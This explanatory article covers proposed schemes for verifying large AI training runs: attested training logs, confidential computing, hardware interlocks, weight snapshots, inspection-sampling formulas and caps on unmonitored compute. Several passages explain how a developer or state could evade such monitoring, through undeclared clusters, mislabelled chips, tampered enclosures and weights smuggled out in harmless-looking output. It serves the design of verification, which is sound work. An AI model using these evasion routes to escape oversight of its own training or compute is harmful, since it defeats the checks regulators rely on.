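# Verifying AI development by attested training logs and caps on unattested compute

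## What the scheme is meant to do

Attested training logs and caps on unattested compute together form a proposed method for checking how companies and states train large AI models. "Compute" means computing power, including both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. A data centre logs the jobs its AI chips run, in a form that an outside inspector can confirm and that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The log relies on attestations, which are signed statements about what a machine is or what it runs. The method also limits the computing capacity that may operate without a confirmed log, so that any work the inspector cannot see stays small.

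The scheme is still a set of designs, and many of its parts have not been built or seriously tested. It is meant for regulators who want to enforce rules on domestic companies, and for states that would limit their own AI work only if they could check that rivals kept to the same limits. Such rules might cap the size of a training run, or require developers to test a model for weapons-related abilities before releasing it widely. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the checking is the same whatever the rule. The inspector has to find out which models, data and code the developer used, and can then run the relevant tests on them.

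### Why computing power

Current techniques are too weak for the ideal form of inspection, which would be to determine what a model can do by examining its inner workings, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on the prospects for checking claims about the most advanced models. The Board considers hardware more promising to inspect. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. The chips fill large data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Governments can withhold chips more easily than algorithms, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can also count chips and measure what they do, and they would need the cooperation of only a few firms, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

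Other inputs would be harder to track. Baker and colleagues point out that electric power has too many other uses. Stored data and algorithms take up very little physical space.

However, counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a design for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) observes that training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ only in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge produce reactor fuel or weapons material depending on how they are configured and how long they run.

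Compute is also an imperfect proxy for danger. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithms improve enough to match the effect of doubling training compute about every nine months, so a given ability takes less and less compute to reach. Models can also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. The article therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations at a fixed level of compute indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI development, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

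### From FLOP to chips

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Total FLOP is like the distance a car has covered, and FLOP per second is like its speed.

Training adjusts a model's internal values using large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but over time a popular service can use far more compute for inference than its developer used for training.

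To estimate the size of a run from the hardware, one multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the running time and by the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the job actually achieves. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so for a run of 10^26 FLOP:

- One H100 at peak speed does 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day.
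- At 40% utilisation it does about 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day.
- The run takes 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19), or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. Supplying 2.9 million chip-days over 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of that, or about 3,200 chips over the same period. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to state the capacity of a mixed cluster as one number.

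The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, halving the utilisation doubles the number of chips. A second method starts from the number of parameters in the model instead of the hardware. The two methods' results can differ by up to a factor of two, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. There is also no agreed standard for what to include. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general knowledge, but the EU's definition also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

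### Legal thresholds and self-reporting

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It also required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

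State laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to these requirements, lists the California act as taking effect in January 2026 and the New York act in January 2027, with annual independent compliance audits in Illinois from 2028. Congress has passed no equivalent. The pending FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

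These regimes start from developers' own reports. Under the AI Act, a provider calculates its own training compute and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission gained powers to investigate and fine providers in August 2026, but its information still comes largely from the companies. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves told the Commission about the security incidents they had that summer.

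A dishonest provider could understate the size of a training run or not report it. To detect understatement, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the provider's hardware-based compute figure with its parameter-based one, and both with the energy the training consumed. A gap of more than tenfold would count as evidence of non-compliance. But a provider that falsified all its figures consistently would pass, because the regulator can only compare one disclosure with another. To confirm the figures directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

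Cloud companies could supply some independent evidence, since they already collect data on customers' workloads for billing. That evidence is weaker when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The Illinois audits will add an outside reviewer, but an auditor who works only from company records would face the same difficulty as the Commission. If a developer never declares a run, there are no figures to compare.

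### What a verifier has to establish

Research on verification uses two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose computing is checked, which may be a company, a data-centre operator or a state. The verifier is the party that checks it, such as a regulator, another state or an international body. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other.

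Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", meaning one that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Inspections therefore only need to make discovery likely enough to deter cheating. The assumption does not cover a prover that openly turns inspectors away, but that refusal would be obvious. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume a violation from such a refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

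The prover also has legitimate secrets. Model weights (the values that training produces), data and code are among an AI company's most valuable property, so a usable scheme has to let the verifier confirm facts about a workload without obtaining any of these secrets.

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four claims to check, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose, for example, that a developer declares one cluster of 50,000 H100s and reports that, for 90 days, 30,000 of them trained a new model, 15,000 served customers and 5,000 stood idle. At 40% utilisation, the training run would total 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just under an agreed limit of 10^26.

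1. The declarations are accurate. If the 15,000 chips listed under inference were really training the same model, the run would total 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and break the limit.
2. The declared work meets the rules. A developer might honestly declare a model that never received a required approval, or training data that contains prohibited biological sequences.
3. The declared cluster does nothing else. In 90 days the 5,000 idle chips could complete a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.
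4. No undeclared clusters exist. The missing chips might stand in a separate building, in an unreported part of a known data centre, or in small groups across many sites.

A prover intent on cheating will cheat on whichever of these claims the verifier checks least well, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. Excellent records from declared sites cannot make up for a poor search for hidden ones. Small violations can also add up, for instance when a prover combines some unreported time on a declared cluster with a modest secret cluster. The proposed remedy is a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each claim at half the overall threshold.

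Their framework covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A 10^25 FLOP training run that uses 3,200 chips for 90 days fits that definition. Some of the smaller jobs it leaves out still matter. Shavit warns that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

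### Why the log and the cap need each other

A log can help to show that a developer did not carry out a forbidden training run, but only if inspectors know about all of the developer's chips. In Shavit's design, inspectors draw a random sample of the chips and match the record on each one to a declared, permitted training run. If every sampled chip passes, a large forbidden run is unlikely to have taken place on the chips from which the sample was drawn. A developer that owned 50,000 chips but declared only 40,000 could pass every inspection and still use the other 10,000 for a forbidden run, so the design also tracks chips through the supply chain.

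The same gap appears in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states. A reader objected that the system would fail if a government and its companies could together build data centres unknown to the verifier. The author agreed and called the problem very important, but left it out of scope because its solutions are "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped". That seems a fair division of the research, but the log still depends on a limit that somebody else has to enforce.

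Tracking is unlikely to be complete. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's logging requires, and governments may be unable to find some of them. A verifier can't reliably detect training runs small enough to fit on these untracked chips. By the arithmetic above, 1,000 unmonitored H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the EU's threshold. The cap on unattested compute determines how large a run could be without being reliably detected.

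A cap without logs limits how much computing a party can do, but the verifier cannot tell a permitted large run from a forbidden one, so the parties would have to ban both or allow both. American export controls on AI chips are close to this. The Commerce Department's rules of October 2022 denied high-performance chips to China partly out of concern that buyers might use them to develop weapons or abuse human rights, but the rules also denied them to harmless users. Baker and colleagues count more than a dozen countries under such controls by 2025. They suggest that if the seller's government could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could pursue the same security aims without shutting out whole countries.

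## How a chip attests to what it runs

A verifier who receives a log over a network needs to know that real AI chips produced it and that those chips were running the agreed software. Remote attestation is the usual way to establish both. Cloud customers already use it to check a rented machine before they send it confidential data.

The technique relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. The holder of a private key can digitally sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

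### Checking one machine

On current data-centre hardware the check has five steps.

1. The manufacturer gives the chip an identity. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each of its Blackwell GPUs at the factory, where neither software nor the host computer can read it, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's own account of the feature. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
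2. The machine measures its software as it starts. Each stage hashes the next stage before handing over control, and the machine folds every hash into one running value: new value = hash(old value + hash of the next component). A change to any component, or to their order, changes the final value. A related feature, secure boot, stops the chip from starting system software that an approving party has not signed.
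3. The verifier sends a nonce, which is a random number it has never used before. The reply has to contain this number, so the prover cannot answer with a report that it saved on an earlier day, when the machine was running different software.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce. The server's main processor (CPU) supplies signed evidence as well, because it is the CPU that sends work to the GPU.
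5. The verifier checks the report. It follows the certificates from the chip's key back to the manufacturer, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. NVIDIA publishes such a list for its own products and runs an online service that makes the comparison.

The check adds little time because it normally happens once, when the machine starts. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a design that adds its own signed evidence to the standard reports, timed 100 attestations of a server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H200. Adding this evidence made the standard check about 1% longer. That figure does not include any effect on the speed of the work that follows.

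A start-up check also can't show that the approved software stayed in place throughout a training run, which can last for months. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways for the verifier to confirm this. An update could permanently remove the option to switch secure boot off, a hardware counter could advance whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, or the verifier could request new reports at random times. Baker and colleagues also note that the first firmware to load attests to itself, so malicious firmware there might hide itself. To rule this out, inspectors may have to scan the memory that stores this firmware on a sample of chips.

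### Confidential computing on current GPUs

Attestation usually comes as part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a processor that keeps data private even from the machine's owner. Vendors sell the combination as "confidential computing". It was available on CPUs first, and NVIDIA extended it to GPUs in 2023 with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes Hopper as the first GPU family to support it.

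This privacy lets a verifier test a model without seeing it. The prover encrypts its model and the verifier encrypts its test questions. Both release their keys only to a particular program that both have read in advance, running on hardware that has passed attestation. The program then outputs a signed result, such as "pass" or "fail", that is too short to leak much else. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation of a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks, with the Singapore AI Safety Institute among its partners.

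NVIDIA's measurements suggest that confidential computing slows inference only slightly. On the company's HGX B300 system running Qwen 3.5, a large open model, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The slowdown comes from encrypting each piece of work sent to the GPU and from slower transfers between CPU and GPU. NVIDIA took these measurements itself, on software tuned for the purpose. They also do not carry over to training, in which thousands of servers exchange data continuously.

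Scale is a more serious gap. NVIDIA lists support for up to eight GPUs joined by encrypted links. The 10^26 FLOP run in the previous section used about 32,000 chips, or 4,000 groups of eight, and linking those groups would require another mechanism. Availability is also limited. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, found that none of the four vendors' programming interfaces it examined exposes NVIDIA's confidential computing to customers. Google, for example, rents out confidential virtual machines but does not offer the protection through the service that runs its Gemini models.

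### From one machine to a training job

Attesting to a training job requires the verifier to know which chips took part. If an unlisted chip can exchange data with the cluster, it can contribute work that the log doesn't record.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose using encryption to control which chips can exchange data. Before the job starts, the prover declares which chips may send data to which others. A security processor beside each chip looks up the public keys of its permitted partners, creates a temporary key for its outgoing data, and sends them that key, encrypted so that only they can read it. Chips outside the declared group cannot read the traffic. The processors could also be required to request permission from an outside body before the cluster forms, which would give the verifier a record of every large cluster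 in advance.

By their estimate, encryption would use a moderate share of the chip's computing power. Encrypting and authenticating a byte takes roughly 75 operations, and an H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours over NVIDIA's fast links. That comes to 6.75 × 10^13 operations a second, or about 3% of what the chip can do. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its own memory would take about 11%.

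Once the verifier knows the members of the cluster, the cluster can sign statements about the whole job, which Baker and colleagues call hardware-backed workload certificates. When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the model weights, training data and user data will be. The attested system software compares the declaration with what the chips do and signs the result. A certificate might state that a given model came from a given combination of code and data. A limited open-source version already exists. Petrie and Aarne describe similar work at two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY's design, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads first, together with a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any code or data that arrives later.

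The certificates go into an append-only log, to which the prover can add entries but whose past entries it cannot quietly change. A common way to build one is a hash chain. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 40, the hashes in entry 41 and everything after it no longer match. The verifier only needs to keep a copy of the latest hash to detect such an edit. (A later section describes logs that also contain hashes of the model's weights during training.)

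A hash chain does not show that the log is complete, because the prover might never have made a certificate for some of its work. Baker and colleagues offer several remedies. The chip can count the certificates it has issued, using a stored counter that can only increase, and report the count with a fresh nonce. Each certificate can also record how many chip-hours the job used, for the verifier to add up. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example supply 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the certificates account for only 97.2 million, the missing 10.8 million equal 5,000 chips running for the whole period. This check works only if the verifier knows how many chips there are and the prover claims to have kept nearly all of them busy.

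A stricter remedy is offline licensing, in which a chip loses some of its functions unless the verifier confirms in time that it has received the chip's certificates. A state might well refuse this because it would give the verifier power over the prover's computers as well as information about them.

### What an entry proves

Each kind of entry answers a narrow question.

| Entry | What it shows if valid | What it leaves open |
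|---|---|---|
| Chip certificate | A genuine chip from a known maker signed the report | Where the chip is and who is using it |
| Start-up measurements | The machine loaded a particular version of its system software | Whether that software has flaws, and whether it stayed in place |
| Hash of the code | The job loaded exactly the file that the prover later shows to an auditor | What the code is for |
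| Hash of the data | The prover cannot substitute other data afterwards | What the data contains and where it came from |
| FLOP total | How much computation the meter recorded | Work on chips without a meter |

The gap in the third row is the hardest to close. A hash confirms that two copies of a program are identical, but someone has to read or test the program to learn what it does. Even the full code may not be enough, since a program's behavior can depend on its data. Baker and colleagues warn that the weights of a forbidden model could leave a cluster hidden in output that looks harmless. The system software therefore cannot treat all input as training data and all output as the declared model.

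They suggest looking at how data moves inside the cluster. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, and the weights are the main output at the end. Nobody has yet shown that software can identify code, weights and data this way when the prover is trying to disguise them. Baker and colleagues list the task among the open research problems.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

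So far the AI chip both runs the computation and supplies the evidence about it. Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would separate these functions by adding a small second processor to monitor the AI chip. A protective casing would enclose both.

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, checks the chip's activity against agreed rules and signs a certificate that the rules were met, without releasing the underlying data. Because it can be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, its designers could publish the full design for others to examine. The parties could update the rules as technology changes, but only if enough of them signed the update.

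In the strongest version, called an interlock, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor's hardware, so the verifier needs to trust the chip's internal workings less. One way to add an interlock to existing machines would be to replace the network card that connects each chip to the rest of the cluster. Network taps, which a later section covers, observe similar traffic from outside the server.

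The casing, or secure enclosure, protects the chip against physical interference. A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs if someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure also erases secret keys or permanently disables the chip if it detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past work. Tamper response is needed when the chip must be prevented from breaking a rule in future.

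#### Counting FLOP across a cluster

Their most detailed example is a count of all the computation behind a trained model. It does not rely on the owner's declarations but follows the data from chip to chip:

1. Each chip is switched off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. Its interlock creates a new identifier for the session and sets that chip's FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its complete list of identifiers and counts.
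4. The receiving interlock adds any identifiers it does not have. Where it already has one, it keeps the higher count.

Listing each chip's FLOP separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's list contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

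This addresses the example in the previous section, in which 15,000 chips listed under inference were helping to train a model. If those chips sent any data to the training cluster, their counts would arrive with it, and the certificate for the finished model would show 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 9.3 × 10^25.

Such a list stays small because each entry needs about 30 bytes, or about 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million chips. A full record of every operation would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would grow by 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. The cluster would have to summarise such a record while running.

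Data from outside the cluster could contain the results of earlier computation, which the count would miss. To address this, an auditor could inspect the data and sign its hash, or the system could impose a waiting period. If each run were capped at 10^26 FLOP and data had to wait three months before entering a new run, reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months, by one estimate. The count also omits computation whose results a chip discards, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic training data.

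All this assumes that each interlock has a reliable figure for its own chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, compares three possible sources for that figure. The cheapest option is to use the counters that already record FLOP on H100s. But they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest choice against someone determined to cheat. Another design spreads up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together take up less than 1% of its area. This avoids dependence on a single part but leaves many parts exposed. A separate guarantee processor is easier to protect physically, but its failure would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

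Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. A FlexHEG prototype exists, but it relies on high-resolution power measurements rather than an interlock. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level political support.

### Physical possession

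The most serious weakness is that the prover usually owns the building and everything in it, and so could physically tamper with the chips. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, NVIDIA did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They judged logs based on it "probably not secure" against a capable actor with unrestricted access. Researchers have since reported further security findings to NVIDIA, including some from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Confidential computing on CPUs has a similar record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions.

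Manufacturers can correct some flaws with a firmware update, but not those in the silicon. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ansari replies that governance hardware only has to make tampering visible, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and cameras do at nuclear sites, rather than prevent it. This fits the covert adversary described earlier, who cheats only if the cheating will go unnoticed. Tampering is also easier to detect in a large training run, which needs thousands of chips, because a cheat would have to tamper with many of them. If a prover had opened 5% of the enclosures in a large data centre, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of finding no altered ones, provided that they always recognised tampering when they saw it.

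Petrie and Aarne believe that states could probably defeat even the best current tamper-resistant enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. When they wrote, only four devices held the highest rating under the main American standard for cryptographic hardware, and those devices don't have to dissipate as much heat as an AI chip, which can produce up to 1,200 watts. Remote attestation of a rival state's chips would therefore still require people to visit the site.

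A domestic regulator has an easier task, because a company would struggle to keep a major effort to break its own chips secret from its staff and the authorities. Petrie and Aarne therefore think today's TEEs may already be good enough for domestic regulation.

### The vendor's keys

NVIDIA fuses the signing keys into its chips, publishes the list of approved measurements and runs the service that checks them. In typical secure-boot systems, the vendor also approves the firmware. If the vendor made a mistake or acted under pressure from its government, every signature could be valid and the conclusion about what the chip is running could still be wrong. This matters most between rivals, since China has little reason to rely on keys that an American company controls.

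Outsiders can also see little of what the signatures cover. When researchers examined NVIDIA's system in 2025, its only open-source part was the kernel module, which connects the operating system to the GPU. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, by the security firm CENSUS, reports that attestation worked as intended in tests of Intel CPUs with H100s in a commercial cloud. But the source code for some of the measured firmware was not available, so a customer could confirm which version was running without being able to find out what it did.

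Several proposals would reduce the vendor's role. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's approval key and giving the authority to the verifier, or having both parties jointly produce the list of approved measurements. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to sign each update. They also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting any result that two of them agree on. Open designs for security processors already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra.

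An open design helps only if the chips in the data centre match it. Inspectors could take a random sample, remove each chip's layers one at a time, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the images with the published design. This destroys the sampled chips, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The work is easier for a small guarantee processor than for an entire GPU, which is a good reason to keep the two separate.

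### Older chips and the time to replace them

Chips older than Hopper have no GPU-level TEE, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that most confidential computing still covers only the CPU. A verifier could account for these chips by other means or count them towards the cap on unattested compute.

New chip hardware would take years to become the norm. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to add FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chip maker starts work. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. Fully integrated hardware can no longer meet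 that date, so the remaining options are software on existing TEEs, firmware updates and add-on parts for machines already in service.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test how well such additions work under attack. Lucid, a start-up that develops verification tools, would install two servers, each with eight H100s, in a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. It wants to test claims about where the chips are, how they are used and which model they have loaded.

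In this design, a replacement management module starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs power readings. TEEs in the CPU and GPU attest to the loaded model, while a programmable network card reports on traffic without keeping its contents. A separate computer in the cluster compares this evidence with the operator's signed description of the job and issues a receipt linked to earlier ones by a hash chain.

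The institute decides how to attack Lucid's system, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. Lucid has agreed that negative findings will be published. The targets include detecting any unauthorised move of the GPUs, fixing every serious vulnerability the tests uncover, and estimating computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. That error would still matter near a legal limit. If the true figure could be 10% higher than the estimate, a run measured at 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP might really have reached 1.02 × 10^26. Power readings could therefore support a FLOP count but not replace it.

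The project has 18 months to run and has not reported any results. Lucid's post presents it as just starting. A later overview by the hardware firm Amodo, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes the testbed as already in operation. Lucid also offers researchers a separate site in Sunnyvale, California, but Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one installed cabinet there and does not guarantee any GPUs. The company says that its European system is not ready for a treaty, and that nobody has solved how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

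## Logging a training run through snapshots of its weights

Attestation can show that a genuine chip is running approved software. To check a rule about training, the verifier also needs log entries that tie the chip to a particular training run. Shavit proposed using snapshots of the model's weights for this. Training changes the weights at every step, and their values at any moment depend on all the data and settings used up to then, so a snapshot taken partway through can identify the run.

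In Shavit's design, firmware on each AI chip occasionally records the weights held in the chip's memory. The prover keeps a full record, called a training transcript, of every training run. Inspectors sample chips from a registry of chip owners and compare the recorded weights with these transcripts.

### Taking a snapshot

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards and place one on each chip. The firmware records a shard in three steps.

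1. At a random moment, it briefly freezes the chip.
2. It copies the shard to the server's main processor, which saves it in the prover's own storage.
3. It computes a hash of the shard and stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work.

The moment of each snapshot has to be random so that the prover cannot prepare for it. The hash commits the prover to the weights without revealing them. When inspectors later ask for the shard behind a hash, only the original data will match.

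Snapshots slow training because the chips in a run work in step and may all have to wait for the frozen one. Shavit's examples assume 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, so each chip is frozen once every ten days on average. Across the 32,000 chips of the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier, that is 3,200 snapshots a day, or one every 27 seconds. If each snapshot delayed the whole cluster by one second, the run would lose about 4% of its time. Shavit did not measure the delay, but expects developers to accept a 1% overhead far more readily than 20%.

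### The training transcript

An inspector can learn very little from a single shard, which is a list of millions or billions of numbers. To account for it, the prover has to supply the transcript of the run that produced it. A transcript contains:

- the settings, including the training code and the random seed (the number from which the software generates all its random choices)
- the training data, in the order the model saw it
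- checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run

Developers already save checkpoints during large runs. Under this scheme they would have to keep them until the inspection, and each checkpoint can take up terabytes. They would also need transcripts for their small runs, because an inspector could not otherwise tell whether a shard came from a small run or a large one.

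A true transcript would let the verifier check whether the run followed many kinds of rules, because it shows how much computation the run used, whether the data included material such as code for cyberattacks, and how much of the training used a particular method. The verifier can also run agreed tests on the finished model.

To protect trade secrets, the prover at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The two sides then use a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The prover loads the real files, and the cluster checks that they match the hashes, repeats parts of the training and outputs only "pass" or "fail". Such clusters don't yet exist, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

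### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors only need to find one chip that took part in a forbidden run. They check each sampled chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can do this at the data centre, or the prover can send the chips to a neutral site.

Shavit gives a formula for the size of the sample:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

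| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period |
| p | Desired probability of catching a forbidden run |
| H | Size, in FLOP, above which a run counts as large |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day |
| T | Length of the training run in days |
| C | Number of chips the prover owns |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period in days |

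Completing H FLOP in T days takes at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a probability of H/(aTC) of being one of them. The chip must also have recorded a snapshot, and with random timing, the probability of at least one snapshot in Tm days is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). The product of these two probabilities is the probability that a single inspection finds evidence. The logarithms give the number of inspections needed to reduce the probability of finding nothing to 1 − p. If a run lasts for several monitoring periods, the factor Tm/T spreads the inspections across them.

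The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H. A snapshot taken during the first H FLOP proves nothing, because the prover might have stopped there. Inspectors need a snapshot from later in the run, and a second H FLOP gives the chips time to record one. To catch every run above 10^26 FLOP, a verifier would therefore set H at 5 × 10^25.

Suppose a prover owns a million H100s, each capable of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day at peak speed. Let T and Tm both be 30 days, f be 0.1 and p be 0.9. (These examples apply the formula to new numbers and are not Shavit's own.) For H = 5 × 10^26:

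- The run needs at least 5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19 × 30), or about 193,000 chips, which is 19.3% of the total.
- The probability that a chip recorded a snapshot is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.
- One inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability of 18.3%.
- The sample is log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.183), or 11.4. Inspecting 12 chips a month is enough.

For H = 10^24, the run needs only 386 of the million chips. One inspection has a 0.037% chance of finding evidence, so inspectors have to examine about 6,300 chips a month. The table also includes two intermediate thresholds.

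| H (FLOP) | Runs covered by the guarantee | Fewest chips needed for H | Inspections a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^27 FLOP and above | 193,000 | 12 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 FLOP and above | 19,300 | 125 |
| 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 FLOP and above | 1,930 | about 1,260 |
| 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP and above | 386 | about 6,300 |

The verifier can inspect just a few chips when a forbidden run would occupy a large share of the prover's chips, but must inspect more as the threshold H falls. This is a problem for a long-lasting agreement because, as algorithms improve, a verifier who wants to keep detecting the training of models with a given ability has to lower H. Faster chips also force the verifier to inspect more of them, since a run needs fewer.

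The formula is conservative because it assumes that every chip runs at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, a run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and the two examples would need only 4 and about 2,500 samples. Shavit also checked whether a prover could avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Stretching a run to 100 times its original length lowered the probability of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would have more opportunities to sample each chip.

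Several companies or states might instead contribute chips to one run, each using only a small part of its own stock. To cover this case, the verifier has to treat them as a single prover, with C equal to the world's total.

### The estimate of 232 inspectors

Shavit used the formula to estimate how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world, with a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its completion. The estimate is based on 10 million chips, more than five times the number in existence in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. This gives about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be needed, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

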